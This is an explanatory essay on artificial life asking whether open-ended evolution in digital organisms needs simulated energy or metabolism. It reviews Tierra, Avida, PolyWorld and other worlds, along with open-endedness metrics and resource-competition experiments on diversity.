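# Metabolism and survival pressure in artificial life: does open-ended intelligence need an environment to draw energy from?

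## The question and the ideas it rests on

Artificial life is the study of life through systems that people build to behave like living things. Some researchers work with chemicals, others with robots, and many with software, where evolution runs fast and can be recorded in full. A typical software world is a shared memory or a grid full of small programs that multiply, with occasional copying errors. A *digital organism* is a program or simulated creature that can evolve because its copies sometimes contain errors. If it makes the copies itself, it is also a *self-replicator*.

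In many of these worlds, an organism must gather some resource, which designers usually call energy, and it dies when its store runs out. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Some think that without such a requirement evolution stops producing anything new, or that nothing in the world is properly alive or intelligent. But organisms also evolve in worlds that have no energy.

Evolution needs only variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction. Suppose one program takes 100 processor steps to copy itself, a mutant takes 90, and their offspring inherit these speeds. If the population starts with one of each, after 900 steps it has 512 originals and 1,024 mutants. After another 900 steps the mutants outnumber the originals four to one. The population has changed even though no program has died and no resource has run short. In a real simulation the memory soon fills, new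 programs overwrite old ones, and the slower line disappears.

### Why artificial worlds stall

Evolution of this kind can stop, because once the copying program is about as fast as its world permits, most further mutations either break it or make no difference. *Open-ended evolution* is evolution that keeps producing new kinds of organism and does not settle into a stable state. Taylor, Bedau and colleagues use roughly this definition in *Open-Ended Evolution* (2016), their report on a workshop in York, and note that some researchers also require the maximum complexity of organisms to increase over time.

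Earth's biosphere is the standard example. A smaller one is the Long-Term Evolution Experiment, in which 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* have evolved separately for more than 60,000 generations. Their fitness (roughly, success at reproducing) follows a curve with no upper limit, according to *The MODES Toolbox* (Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues, 2019).

Software has mostly done worse. Tierra, an early world of self-replicating programs, produced complex and varied organisms at first, but every run eventually reached a state where the only new mutations had no effect on reproduction. Tim Taylor, the first author of the York report, writes in *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)* (2020) that this kind of stall started the research field. De Pinho and Sinapayen write in *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests* (March 2026) that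 still no artificial life system seems to have matched the biosphere.

Part of the difficulty is that novelty alone is easy to produce. If selection favours longer strings of ones and zeros, evolution will produce new, longer strings for as long as the computer runs, but nobody would call the result a biosphere. A 2019 model by Arend Hintze illustrates the same problem. Its agents move around a grid following genes that mean left, right or forward, and they score more for visiting squares that few others have crossed. The complexity of the genomes grew exponentially. Hintze argued that the model met every requirement anyone had proposed for open-endedness, but conceded that the behaviour was underwhelming.

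Taylor disputes that the requirements were met, and explains the disappointment with a distinction from his earlier paper, *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (2018). Exploratory novelty recombines or adjusts what a world already contains, as when a simulated creature evolves legs of a new length. Expansive novelty requires a new description built from familiar concepts, such as legged walking in a world that had only slithering. Transformational novelty introduces a new concept, such as flight where every creature had lived on the ground. Hintze's walkers could produce only exploratory novelty, because their genes encoded their moves directly and the grid had no physics that could give rise to other kinds of action.

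### Taylor's five requirements

The list that Hintze claimed to have satisfied included the one from Taylor (2015), in *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems*. It has five entries, which Taylor takes to be necessary and, together, sufficient:

1. Robustly reproductive individuals, meaning organisms tough enough to survive until they have reproduced at least once.
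2. A medium that allows a practically unlimited diversity of individuals and interactions.
3. Individuals capable of producing offspring more complex than themselves.
4. Mutational pathways that often lead from one viable organism to another that is about as fit, or fitter.
5. Drive for continued evolution.

The list does not include an energy supply, but one could fit under the fifth entry, drive. Drive requires selection, which can come from competition for a limited resource, and Taylor says this resource may be matter, energy or space. A fixed shortage would not be enough, because once organisms cope with it well, selection favours keeping them as they are. For the drive to continue, what counts as a good design has to keep changing, and in nature it changes largely because the other organisms are evolving too.

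Energy can help with that as well. In an earlier abstract, *Exploring the Concept of Open-Ended Evolution* (2012), Taylor describes how organisms that consume, transform and excrete nutrients and energy form a food web, so a change in one species alters the conditions for the rest. But he lists other links that would have the same effect: physical forces, signals, and changes organisms make to their surroundings.

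The first entry on Taylor's list also leaves room for metabolism, though less obviously. Living bodies must work constantly to avoid decay, while a digital organism stays intact without any work unless the designer builds decay into the world. Taylor calls the importance of such self-maintenance for open-ended evolution a significant open question, so his list should not be read as rejecting metabolism.

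Not everyone accepts the fifth entry in this form. At the York workshop, Nathaniel Virgo argued that ecology might be unnecessary, and that a sufficiently rich set of possible designs, larger populations and more computer time might be enough. Taylor has since said that the 2015 discussion mostly assumed self-reproducing organisms. He prefers his later framework, which also covers worlds where an outside program selects and copies the agents.

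### How researchers measure open-endedness

The older of the two main toolkits is *evolutionary activity statistics*. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, first choose a type of component to follow, such as a genotype (one particular genome) or a biological family. Each component *i* gets a counter, aᵢ(t), which goes up by one for every time step in which the component exists. The sum of the counters of everything present at time *t* is the total activity:

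A(t) = Σ aᵢ(t)

The mean activity is A(t) divided by the diversity D(t), the number of components present. Another statistic, new activity, covers components that have only just lasted long enough to suggest they are useful.

Components can also last by luck, so Bedau and colleagues run a "neutral shadow" alongside the simulation. Every birth or death in the simulation triggers one in the shadow, but the shadow picks the parent or victim at random, so survival there doesn't depend on how well adapted a component is. Activity in the simulation above the shadow's level counts as adaptive. They then sort systems into those with no adaptive activity, those where it stays bounded, and those where it grows without bound.

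The fossil record fell into the unbounded class, but John Holland's Echo did not, even though its agents take up resources, fight over and trade them, and are subject to what the paper calls a "metabolic tax". This is early evidence that such a tax does not by itself produce endless novelty, at least in the single-site version of Echo used in the paper.

These statistics have a known flaw. A component that never changes keeps adding to its counter, so a world that no longer produces anything new can still appear active. Alastair Channon proposed using the median instead of the mean, which helps until more than half of the components have stopped changing. *Flow-Lenia* (2025), a study of patterns of simulated matter, takes another fix from earlier work, adding to a component's count only while its share of the population is growing. But it treats any two different sets of parameters as separate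 species, even if the difference is tiny or doesn't affect what the creature does. In every version, the researcher has to decide beforehand what to count, which makes it easy to miss a new kind of unit, such as a colony that begins to reproduce as a whole.

De Pinho and Sinapayen show how much the result can depend on these choices. Their world has a full energy budget, in which agents gain energy by eating one another, lose some at every step just by existing, and die at zero. The components were individual gene values, such as a speed of 3. Over 20 runs of 2 million steps each, total activity looked unbounded in 8, bounded in 4 and unclear in 8. With the shadow subtracted, no run passed: new activity stayed mostly at zero, and the other normalised statistics were bounded or falling. They judged the curves by eye, and they acknowledge that the result might differ if they counted individuals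 or species, or changed the energy input or the energy agents lose by existing. The result is evidence against open-endedness in this world at these settings, but fairly weak evidence against energy budgets in general.

Passing a test also needs careful interpretation. As of 2016, Channon's Geb, a world of coevolving agents with neural networks, was the only artificial system to have passed the stricter, shadow-corrected test. Yet Channon reported that the behaviours evolving in it became harder to see as a run went on. His *A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution* (2024) combines five analysis methods to test for continuing adaptive novelty and growing complexity. De Pinho and Sinapayen applied its first three steps.

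In the newer toolkit, MODES, Dolson and colleagues replace the shadow with a simpler filter, which keeps a component only if it still has descendants a set number of generations later. They then take four separate measurements of the remaining components and give no single pass-or-fail result.

| Measure | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Components absent at the previous check | Whether they are new or old forms coming back |
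| Novelty | Components that have never passed the filter before | Whether the new form does anything interesting |
| Complexity | The most sites in any one genome whose loss lowers fitness | Interactions between sites; fragile genomes can look more complex than robust ones |
| Diversity (the "ecology" metric) | How many kinds there are and how evenly the population divides among them | Whether the kinds affect one another |

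In practice, a system can satisfy some of these readings and not others. In one test, Dolson and colleagues evolved strings of 20 bits, scored by a random table, and added a rule that similar strings lower each other's scores. This creates *frequency-dependent selection*, in which a type does worse as it becomes common. Change and diversity rose, but by the end novelty was no higher than without the rule, presumably because the population was circling among strings it had already found. The set-up did not include energy, so high diversity in an energy-limited world may not be due to the energy limit.

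They also tested Avida, a widely used world of self-replicating programs. When organisms could gain only by copying faster, complexity rose, fell back and levelled off. It was still rising at the end of the experiment when they could also get extra processor time by solving nine logic problems. The difference was that the environment offered something to exploit, in this case processor time.

López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, argue that some MODES measures make sense only in Avida. That seems too strong, given the bit-string tests, but the complexity measure does need a genome whose parts can be knocked out one at a time. Channon, Bedau and colleagues (2024), in *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution*, conclude that general measures need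 to be used alongside measures designed for the particular world. They also find considerable agreement about the signs of open-endedness but much less about its causes.

### Two kinds of energy

The electricity that powers a simulation explains very little about whether evolution inside it stays open-ended. Every digital organism already lives on that flow of energy in one sense, yet Tierra stalled while its electricity was still running.

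Electricity is usually irrelevant because selection acts only on differences that affect survival or reproduction. If a mutation makes the processor draw one per cent more power but the program copies itself at the same speed, the mutant leaves as many offspring as before, and only the electricity bill changes. If the owner cannot pay and switches the machine off, every organism stops at once, however much power it used, so there is still no selection between them.

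Simulated energy is different because the rules of the world make each organism's survival depend on it. If running an instruction uses up one unit and an organism with no units dies, a wasteful mutation can kill. The unit is just a number in memory, and it has these effects because the designer wrote those rules.

Processor time can be either part of the background or a resource. It is part of the background when every program receives the same amount regardless of what it does. In Avida's logic environment it is a resource, because organisms that solve problems run faster and so reproduce sooner. A designer could also make real power consumption a selection pressure, for instance by deleting the programs that use the most electricity.

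### Three claims, and what would count as evidence

Arguments that artificial life needs energy tend to run together three claims that call for different evidence.

The *scarcity claim* is that evolution needs something in short supply. This looks false if taken literally, since the faster copier in the earlier example gained ground while nothing was scarce. A more careful version is that *sustained adaptation* needs scarcity, because without limits poor designs are never removed. One could test this by varying how much of a resource is available and watching whether organisms keep improving. The test must also track which resource is short, because nearly every simulation runs out of space, including most that have no energy.

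The *energy-flow claim* is that endless novelty needs a continuing supply of energy from outside the organisms. The relevant experiments vary the *energy flux*, the rate at which new units of energy enter the world, while holding everything else fixed, and track novelty and complexity over long runs. If evolution stalls in a world that has energy, this shows only that energy is not sufficient. It stalled in Echo, and also in a simulated protocell, a minimal chemical cell with its own metabolism, which Steen Rasmussen described at York and which evolved only to optimise its metabolic rate. Refuting the claim that energy is necessary would require a world with no simulated energy that kept producing new kinds of organism.

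The *metabolism claim* is that meaning or intelligence requires a body that must feed itself. *Metabolism* here means a system's use of energy to build and maintain itself. Experiments can settle part of the claim. If an agent that did not need to feed itself solved the same range of problems as one that did, that would be evidence against the part about intelligence, but not against the view that nothing can *matter* to a system with nothing to lose. That view depends on what meaning is, so assessing it also requires philosophical argument.

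With all three, evidence that something helps can be mistaken for evidence that it is necessary. If adding an energy requirement increases diversity in one world, it helps there, but some other pressure might have worked as well. A single clear counterexample would disprove necessity. Supporting it is harder because runs are finite, and some participants at York suggested treating artificial worlds as unbounded by default, since those that stall may only need more time and space. The best available method is to remove one condition at a time. L. B. Soros did this with three conditions in Chromaria, a world of coloured circles that can reproduce only after finding a place that matches their own colour. One of the conditions was that creatures must pass some test before reproducing. Dolson and colleagues report strong evidence that change and novelty depended on all three conditions. That finding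 is limited to Chromaria, where the test involved colour and not energy.

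## How digital organisms are made to pay for existence

Simulated worlds differ a lot in how organisms get and spend energy, and in what happens when they run out. In Tierra and the standard version of Avida, organisms cannot starve, even though the designers describe processor time as energy. Other worlds deduct energy from each organism at every step and remove any that runs out.

### Tierra: processor time as energy

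The ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra in the early 1990s. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, he compares the way its programs use processor time to organise memory with the way living things use energy, mostly from the sun, to organise matter. Each run starts with one hand-written program of 80 instructions in a block of memory, the "soup", that has room for about 60,000. This ancestor measures its own length, reserves that much empty memory, copies itself there one instruction at a time, and then releases the copy to run independently. Making the first copy takes 839 processor steps.

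Every program has its own simulated processor, but the real computer runs the programs in turn. Each program executes a small batch of instructions, called its time slice, and then waits while the others run. A newborn joins the queue just ahead of its mother, so it waits a full round before it first runs. A program gets its slice automatically and cannot save it for later.

The size of the slice affects which programs do well. Suppose copying takes ten steps per instruction, so that a program of 80 instructions needs 800 steps and one of 40 needs 400. If every slice is 20 steps, the long program needs 40 turns and the short one only 20, so selection favours short programs. If the slice is proportional to length, say 20 steps for the long program and 10 for the short one, both need 40 turns and length makes no difference. Ray made the slice proportional to length raised to a power *k*, which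 he could set. The number of turns needed is then proportional to length raised to the power 1 − *k*, so values of *k* below 1 favour short programs and values above 1 favour long ones.

Programs also need space for their offspring. Once the soup is about 80 per cent full, which takes roughly 375 programs of the ancestor's length, a routine called the reaper starts killing programs. Newborns join the bottom of its queue, and it always kills the program at the top. A program can move up a place when it executes an instruction that causes an error, and down a place when it succeeds at one of two difficult instructions. Badly flawed programs therefore die early, while the others become more likely to die as they age.

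None of these deaths results from running out of energy. Taylor and Hallam, in *Studying Evolution with Self-Replicating Computer Programs*, argue that because Tierran programs get their energy "for free", Ray had to add a separate and somewhat arbitrary rule for which of them die. The queue also effectively limits lifespan, and global settings fix the accuracy of copying, so evolution can improve a program mainly by making it reproduce faster.

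### Parasites without hunger

When Tierra's settings favoured small size, the best programs shrank to 22 instructions and copied themselves in 146 steps, almost six times as fast as their ancestor. But many programs got smaller by using their neighbours' code.

Tierran programs locate code by searching memory for short patterns. A program cannot overwrite its neighbours, but it can read and run their code. In the ancestor, one pattern marks the copying routine and another marks the end of the program, and a single mutation can make the two identical. The mutant then miscalculates its own length as 45 instructions and copies only that much, so its offspring has no copying routine. When the offspring searches for one, it may find the pattern in a nearby program and run that program's code.

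The programs Ray called parasites run their hosts' code on their own processor time. They take no energy from their hosts and harm them only by competing with them. When hosts become scarce, the parasites' searches fail and cause errors, which move the parasites up the reaper's queue. They die off, the hosts recover, and the cycle repeats.

Later in the same arms race, "hyper-parasites" did take energy. When a parasite runs a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine keeps control and replaces the parasite's record of its own location and length with the hyper-parasite's. From then on, the parasite's processor makes copies of the hyper-parasite. This drove the parasites extinct. Programs of 61 instructions that could reproduce only beside similar neighbours then took over, until cheaters of 27 instructions got between them and captured control as it passed from one to the next.

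Parasites could also help to preserve variety in Tierra. Ray once turned off mutation and started the soup with 20 sizes of self-sufficient program. Only eight sizes were left after 30 million instructions, but when he added one type of parasite, 16 were left, including the parasite. Taylor and Hallam are less impressed by the parasites, because Tierra's language lets a jump land in a neighbour's code as easily as in the program's own, which makes parasitism likely. Even so, exploitation, defence and cheating clearly don't require organisms that must feed themselves, since no program in Tierra ever had to find food.

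### Avida: earning a faster processor

Avida, created by Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown in 1993, also treats processor time as energy, but its organisms can earn more of it. *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, by Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, describes a well-known experiment in which executing one instruction uses one unit of energy, and every organism receives a base amount of energy in proportion to the length of its genome.

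An organism can raise this income by reading in strings of 32 ones and zeros and outputting the correct result of a logic function. It has only one logic instruction, NAND, which gives 0 when both inputs are 1 and gives 1 otherwise, so it must build the other functions by combining NANDs. The simplest functions double its income. The hardest, EQU, identifies the positions at which two strings match, and multiplies income by 32. Each function pays only once in an organism's life, but the rewards multiply together:

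income ∝ genome length × product of rewards

An organism that performs NOT, AND and EQU runs at 2 × 4 × 32 = 256 times its basic rate, and one that performs all nine functions runs at about 33.5 million times its basic rate. These rates are relative, because the simulation executes an average of 30 instructions per organism in each unit of time, regardless of how well the organisms perform. Doubling every organism's multiplier would therefore not make any of them run faster.

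An organism that performs no functions still gets its basic share and can reproduce. It dies when another organism's offspring takes over its cell. The world has 3,600 cells, and each newborn goes into its parent's cell or one of the eight around it. Faster neighbours tend to overwrite organisms with small shares. In some set-ups, including the one in *An interplay of resource availability, population size and mutation rate*, performing a function also uses up part of an external resource.

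Lenski and colleagues found that EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when they rewarded all nine functions, but in none of 50 when they rewarded only EQU, even though the EQU-only populations tried more genotypes on average. The organisms received a basic supply of energy in both cases, so that supply alone was not enough for EQU to evolve. Smaller rewards for simpler functions were also necessary, because those functions could then be combined into EQU.

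### Three kinds of account

*Energy as a driver of diversity in open-ended evolution* (Hoverd and Stepney) calls Tierra a "use it or lose it" model, in which a program loses whatever part of its allowance it does not use. Standard Avida works the same way, except that organisms can earn a larger allowance.

In Stringmol, a simulated chemistry from the University of York, molecules share a common pool of energy. The molecules are strings of symbols, and when two of them bind, one runs as a program that may copy the other. According to *Maximizing the Adjacent Possible in Automata Chemistries* (Hickinbotham, Clark and colleagues, 2016), each binding and each executed instruction uses one unit of energy. New units enter the container at every time step, and unused ones remain available to any molecule. Chance determines which molecules use them. If one of 100 identical molecules could leave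 a unit unused, it would have only about a 1 in 100 chance of using that unit later, so selection would not favor saving energy.

Stringmol also removes molecules at random over time, even when the container isn't crowded. In Tierra and Avida, organisms die only to make room for new ones, so a population that stopped copying itself could stay in memory indefinitely, whereas in Stringmol it would die out. Hickinbotham and colleagues wanted extinction to be possible because it puts pressure on molecules to replicate. However, a molecule cannot store resources to delay its own removal.

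In the remaining design, each organism has its own store of energy. Taylor and Hallam used this design in Cosmos, a successor to Tierra in which programs must capture and store energy before they can use it. An organism's chance of dying depends on how much energy it has stored, so Cosmos doesn't need a reaper's queue or a fixed lifespan. PolyWorld's creatures, which move around a flat landscape and eat food that grows there, also have individual stores. So do the creatures made of springs and feet in the world Hoverd and Stepney built to test whether energy increases diversity.

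| Way of life | Allowance lost if unspent (Tierra) | Common pool (Stringmol) | Private store (PolyWorld) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoarding | Impossible | Impossible, since any molecule can use what another leaves | Possible, up to the size of the store |
| Predation | No store to take, but programs can hijack each other's processors | No private store to take | Possible |
| Scavenging | Dead code can still run, but contains no energy | No energy left in decayed molecules | Possible, because carcasses become food |
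| Provisioning young | Impossible | Impossible | Possible |

An organism that hoards food can survive when food is scarce, and its hoard also makes it worth eating. Taylor and Hallam hoped that this would lead to predators in Cosmos, and then to an arms race between predators and prey.

If attacks drain a victim's only store of energy, a creature killed in a fight leaves a body with no energy for others to eat. In *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld*, Yaeger avoids this by giving each creature two energy stores. Eating fills both and activity drains both, but an attack drains only the one called health energy. When health energy reaches zero, the creature dies and its body becomes food worth whatever energy is in the other store. Hoverd and Stepney simply add all of the victim's energy to the eater's store.

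Whether scavenging can evolve depends on what happens to an organism's energy when it dies. Hoverd and Stepney's general scheme allows organisms to live on carrion or, like dung beetles, on waste. Their simulation leaves this out. A creature that dies without being eaten disappears along with any energy it still had, so nothing can evolve to live on the dead.

Parents can also pass energy to their young. In Cosmos, the child gets half of its parent's store. Hoverd and Stepney also divide the store equally, after checking that the parent has enough energy to build the child's body. In PolyWorld, where each child has two parents, a gene sets the fraction of energy that each parent gives, so this fraction can evolve.

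Researchers have since added some of these ways of life to Avida. Its parasites run inside a host and take a share of the host's processor time, usually 80 per cent, according to the International Society for Artificial Life. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* (Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues, 2013) also describes predators in Avida that gain in proportion to what their prey has accumulated.

### The energy budget

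Most private stores follow the same basic rule at each time step:

next balance = balance + intake − upkeep − cost of actions

If an organism's energy balance reaches zero, it dies. If the balance rises above a threshold, the organism can reproduce, and it then passes part of its energy to the offspring. An organism also uses energy for upkeep, even when it does nothing. In Hoverd and Stepney's world, upkeep increases with the complexity of the body. In PolyWorld, it includes a fixed amount plus more for each neuron and each connection between neurons, so a larger brain has to help the organism gain enough energy to cover the extra upkeep.

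Suppose an organism uses 1 unit of energy per step to stay alive and finds food containing 3 units with probability *p* at each step. If nothing else uses energy, it gains 3*p* − 1 units per step on average and breaks even at *p* = 1/3. At *p* = 1/2 it gains an average of half a unit per step, so it needs about 40 steps to save 20 units.

Averages hide the risk of starving along the way. At *p* = 1/2, each step either adds 2 units or takes away 1. Let *r* be the probability that the organism's balance ever falls one unit below its current level. Half the time this happens immediately. Otherwise the organism gains 2 units and would then have to lose 3, one after another, which has probability *r*³. So

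*r* = ½ + ½*r*³

and the relevant solution is *r* ≈ 0.618. An organism with *n* units starves eventually with probability *r*ⁿ, assuming it doesn't reproduce and its store has no upper limit. That is about 62 per cent if it starts with one unit, 9 per cent with five, and less than 1 per cent with ten. At the break-even point of *p* = 1/3, the organism is certain to starve eventually, no matter how much it starts with.

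This is why savings and gifts from parents can matter so much under a private account. But selection will not necessarily favour parents that give more to each child. Suppose a parent has 10 units of energy to give away and new bodies take no energy to build. One child with all 10 units will almost certainly escape starvation, but ten children with one unit each will produce nearly four survivors on average. If each body takes 3 units to build, the parent gets the most survivors per unit by giving each child a further 3 units. The best amount to give each child therefore depends on the energy requirements the designer sets.

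### Is it really energy?

One could object that none of this is energy, since Yaeger could have called PolyWorld's energy units money without changing how the simulation runs.

Selection responds to what the units do, although the objection to their name is correct. After a Tierra run of 15 billion instructions, in which each program's time slice was equal to the amount of memory it had reserved, Ray found a program with a genome of 36 instructions that reserved space for 72. It therefore received twice as much processor time as its real length would have given it. The trick meant that its copying loop took 6 steps per instruction copied instead of 5, but with double the time this was equivalent to only 3. Ray had not planned for programs to exaggerate their size, but his rule rewarded those that did.

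PolyWorld had a similar loophole. On his page *Polyworld Movies*, Yaeger recalls that early versions gave every newborn a good supply of energy without taking any from its parents. For a while he got only populations of "indolent cannibals", which stayed in one place, mated with each other, killed each other and ate the dead, because children were a free source of food. After he began deducting the offspring's energy from the parents, he still sometimes saw clusters and swarms, but the static cannibal populations never came back. This is an informal recollection, not a controlled experiment, but the explanation is convincing because the old rule created energy with every birth.

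Physical energy cannot appear from nothing, and it becomes less useful as organisms use it. Simulated energy has these properties only if the designer programs them in. If a simulation would run identically with its energy renamed "money", its results are evidence about a scarce quantity that organisms can gain, store and lose. The results support a claim about energy in particular only if the simulation includes a property distinctive to energy.

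Another risk is that the designer's choices determine the result. Taylor and Hallam quote the mathematical biologist Robert May, who worried that the conclusions of such work might be "inadvertently built into the program". As a partial remedy, they suggest changing one factor at a time and comparing the outcomes, as Lenski and colleagues did when they removed the rewards for simpler functions.

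## What limited resources do to diversity

In *Adaptive Radiation from Resource Competition in Digital Organisms*, Chow, Wilke and colleagues (2004) varied the resource supply in Avida a millionfold and found the most species at intermediate levels. When resources were much scarcer or much more abundant, the average number of species fell towards one.

### Nine resources, at most six species

In most earlier Avida experiments, an organism earned the same reward for performing a logic function however many others performed it. Chow and colleagues instead tied each of the nine functions to its own *depletable resource*, which yields less to each organism as more use it. Each resource flowed into a shared pool at a constant rate, and 1 per cent of the pool's contents drained away per update, Avida's unit of time. The inflow was the same for all nine resources within a run but varied between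 runs, from 0.1 to 100,000 units per update.

The population always had 3,000 organisms and no spatial structure, so a newborn could replace any organism in the world. There were no predators or parasites. Every run started with copies of one program that could reproduce but not perform any of the functions. Chow and colleagues did 25 runs at each inflow, normally for 400,000 updates.

These programs reproduce asexually, so Chow and colleagues used family trees rather than interbreeding to define species. They measured the distance between two organisms by counting the mutated generations separating them from their latest common ancestor, then used an algorithm to group close relatives into clusters. Where several species coexisted, the tree had split early and the branches had lasted to the end of the run. *Ecology, Spatial Structure, and Selection Pressure* (2024) gives functions in Avida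 separate resource pools to create ecological competition, and reports that ecology strongly affects the shape of the family trees.

The average was about 3.5 species at an inflow of 10, about three at inflows of 100 and 1,000, and close to one at 0.1. No run ended with more than six. The number also levelled off with time. In *Speciation in Digital Organisms* (Chow, 2005), doubling the length of the runs at an inflow of 10 left the average at around 3.5.

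These averages depend partly on the threshold the algorithm uses to separate species. Chow set it using runs with unlimited resources, where there should be only one species, and accepted that it would split about a quarter of those populations in two. An average slightly above one may therefore not indicate real diversity. But the average still peaked at intermediate supply with stricter thresholds, and also when the runs began with evolved programs that could already perform all nine functions.

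Ecologists have a rule of thumb, the competitive exclusion principle, that two species cannot coexist indefinitely if they depend on exactly the same limiting resource. Nine resources should therefore support up to nine species. Chow suggests that the populations had fewer than nine because some functions are easy to add, so several species perform them and leave less for a possible specialist. In one community of six species, one used a single resource and another used five.

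### Why rare types gain

Suppose 90 organisms use resource A, 10 use resource B, and each can absorb at most 1 unit. If 20 units of each resource arrive, each A user gets about 0.22 units, while each B user gets the maximum of 1. The B users get over four times as much as the A users, so they reproduce faster and become more common.

Their advantage shrinks as they spread. Once there are 50 of each type, each individual gets 0.4 units. If the B users then increase to 60 by chance, they get 0.33 units each while the 40 A users get 0.5, and the A users recover. This is frequency-dependent selection, and here it protects both types from extinction.

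If 100 units of each resource arrive, there are 1.11 units for each of the 90 A users and 10 for each of the B users, but every user absorbs only 1. Rarity no longer brings any advantage, so whichever type copies itself faster takes over. At an inflow of 60, the rarer type still has some protection, but less, because B users get more than A users only until the number of A users has fallen to 60. After that, every user gets 1.

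Chow and colleagues tested whether selection of this kind was maintaining the species in their experiments. They took a community of six species, turned off mutation, and made each species in turn rare among the other five. The rare species recovered every time, and the community returned to the same balance. At the highest resource inflow, however, the resources for the simplest functions could support the whole population, and a single fast-copying species dominated.

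Very low supply removes diversity for a different reason. If only 0.2 units of each resource arrive in the example, each A user gets about 0.002 units and each B user gets 0.02. The rare type still gets nine times as much, but if performing either function slows an organism's copying by the equivalent of 0.05 units, both types do worse than an organism that performs neither and lives on the basic energy that Avida gives to everyone. At the lowest inflows, the organisms that came to dominate did live on this basic energy, as their ancestor had.

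### Scarcity without a free income

This suggests that the fall in diversity at low supply depends on the basic allotment of processor time that Avida's organisms always receive. *Tapes Together Strong* (2026) also contrasts its own energy-limited programs with Avida, where a scheduler hands out processor time from outside. Experiments could test this with organisms that have no energy source other than the limited resource.

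*Trade-offs drive resource specialization and the gradual establishment of ecotypes* (Østman, Lin and Adami, 2013) describes such a model. Its organisms are lists of numbers, each giving the ability to use one resource, and their fitness comes entirely from the resources they consume. At high supply one generalist type took over, as in Avida. As supply fell, the number of types rose, and unlike in Avida, it stayed high even at very low supply. Østman and colleagues found that specialists evolved readily in populations "on the brink of starvation". They attribute the difference from Avida to its organisms' ability to reproduce slowly without any resources, which weakens selection between the types.

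But these populations could not starve, because the model kept their size fixed. If every organism's resource intake falls by half, their relative chances of reproducing stay the same. When Østman and colleagues let the population size vary, low supply quickly led to extinction. Above a certain supply, the populations became too large to simulate conveniently, so the usable range of supply was only about twentyfold. Within that range, the results were similar to those from fixed populations of the same size.

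Scarcity alone also did not maintain several types in this model. When being good at using many resources carried no penalty, about two lineages persisted for a while, but one replaced the other if the simulation ran long enough without mutation. The model also made 70 per cent of mutations destroy an ability completely, which favours specialists. Without those mutations, the average number of types did not exceed two at any setting Østman and colleagues tried. So their result supports the fairly narrow claim that competition for several scarce resources can produce specialists if something stops one organism from being good at everything.

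### Bodies made of springs

Hoverd and Stepney also reported a peak at intermediate supply, in a world where organisms can run out of energy. Their creatures are networks of springs joined at the feet, with at least one foot serving as a mouth and another as a heart. A creature eats another by bringing its mouth close to the other's heart. It can also absorb energy from its surroundings, and the amount depends on the energy flux and the area its body encloses. A creature made of two feet and one spring encloses no area, so it has to hunt.

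Hoverd and Stepney expected that this choice between hunting and absorbing energy would produce a wider range of body sizes. They compared creatures by mutation distance, the number of times the genome had changed along the line of descent from the original seed. The results came from more than 40 runs and more than 350,000 creatures.

| World | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Energy flux of 50 | No creature beyond mutation distance 73 |
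| Energy flux of 70 | No creature beyond mutation distance 94 |
| Energy flux of 80 | Middle half of body areas from 280 to 2,170 at mutation distance 200 |
| Energy flux of 100 | Narrower range of areas than at 80 |
| No energy model | Middle half of body areas from 140 to 238 at mutation distance 200 |

Populations always died out below a flux of 80. At 80, the middle half of body areas spanned 1,890 units, about 19 times the span of 98 in the world without energy. Hoverd and Stepney concluded that diversity is greatest at a critical flux. Populations die before they can diversify when the flux is lower, and they face little pressure when it is higher because surviving is so easy.

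The paper overstates its case when it describes the differences between the two versions of the program as minor and attributes the gap in diversity to energy. The versions also had different rules for reproduction. In the version with energy, a creature could reproduce whenever it had enough energy to build a child, whereas in the version without, it reproduced only when it ate another creature. A stationary creature that never hunted could therefore leave offspring only in the version with energy, even though staying alive in the other required none. Some of the extra diversity may have come from allowing creatures to reproduce without killing.

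A bigger problem is that body area, the measure of diversity, also determined how creatures absorbed energy in the energy world. Adding the energy model therefore put new selection pressure on the trait that Hoverd and Stepney measured. A wider range of areas shows that the energy model affected area, but the creatures might not have differed more in other ways, such as how they moved or hunted.

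Their figures also pool creatures from separate runs. If the creatures in one run all became large and those in another all stayed small, the combined range would be wide even though neither population was diverse. Chow and colleagues avoided this by counting the species in each run before averaging.

The comparison between fluxes of 80 and 100 is better evidence because both used the same reproduction rule. It supports the idea that more energy can mean less variety, at least in body size. To test whether energy itself caused the larger gap, one could let creatures in both worlds reproduce without killing, remove the link between area and energy intake, and count the ways of life that coexist within each run.

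Hoverd and Stepney acknowledge that even the most varied populations contained only variations on bodies made of feet and springs. They say their simulation is not fully open-ended because its body parts and types of mutation are fixed.

### Complexity without diversity

Avida populations have evolved complex functions without splitting into several species, so these experiments on diversity don't show which supply of energy produces the most complex organisms. In the 2003 experiment by Lenski and colleagues, the complex function EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. The rewards did not run out, and an organism that performed EQU got the same bonus whether it was alone or one of thousands, so being rare gave no advantage. Populations under these rules usually converge on a single generalist.

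The evolution of EQU was still complicated. In one population that Lenski and colleagues traced in full, EQU appeared at the 111th mutated step from the ancestor. The first organism to perform it had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them destroyed the function. The mutation just before had broken NAND, a simpler function, and cut fitness by more than half. When Lenski and colleagues reversed that mutation in the first organism to perform EQU, it lost the function, which showed that the harmful mutation had been necessary in that genome.

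They also tried 36 environments that gave no reward for one or two of the simpler functions. EQU evolved in 124 of 360 populations, or 34 per cent, compared with 46 per cent when every function was rewarded. It evolved at least once in each of the 36 environments, so no particular simpler function was essential. *Different evolutionary paths to complexity for small and large populations* (2016), another Avida study of complexity, also uses an unlimited supply of resources for each function.

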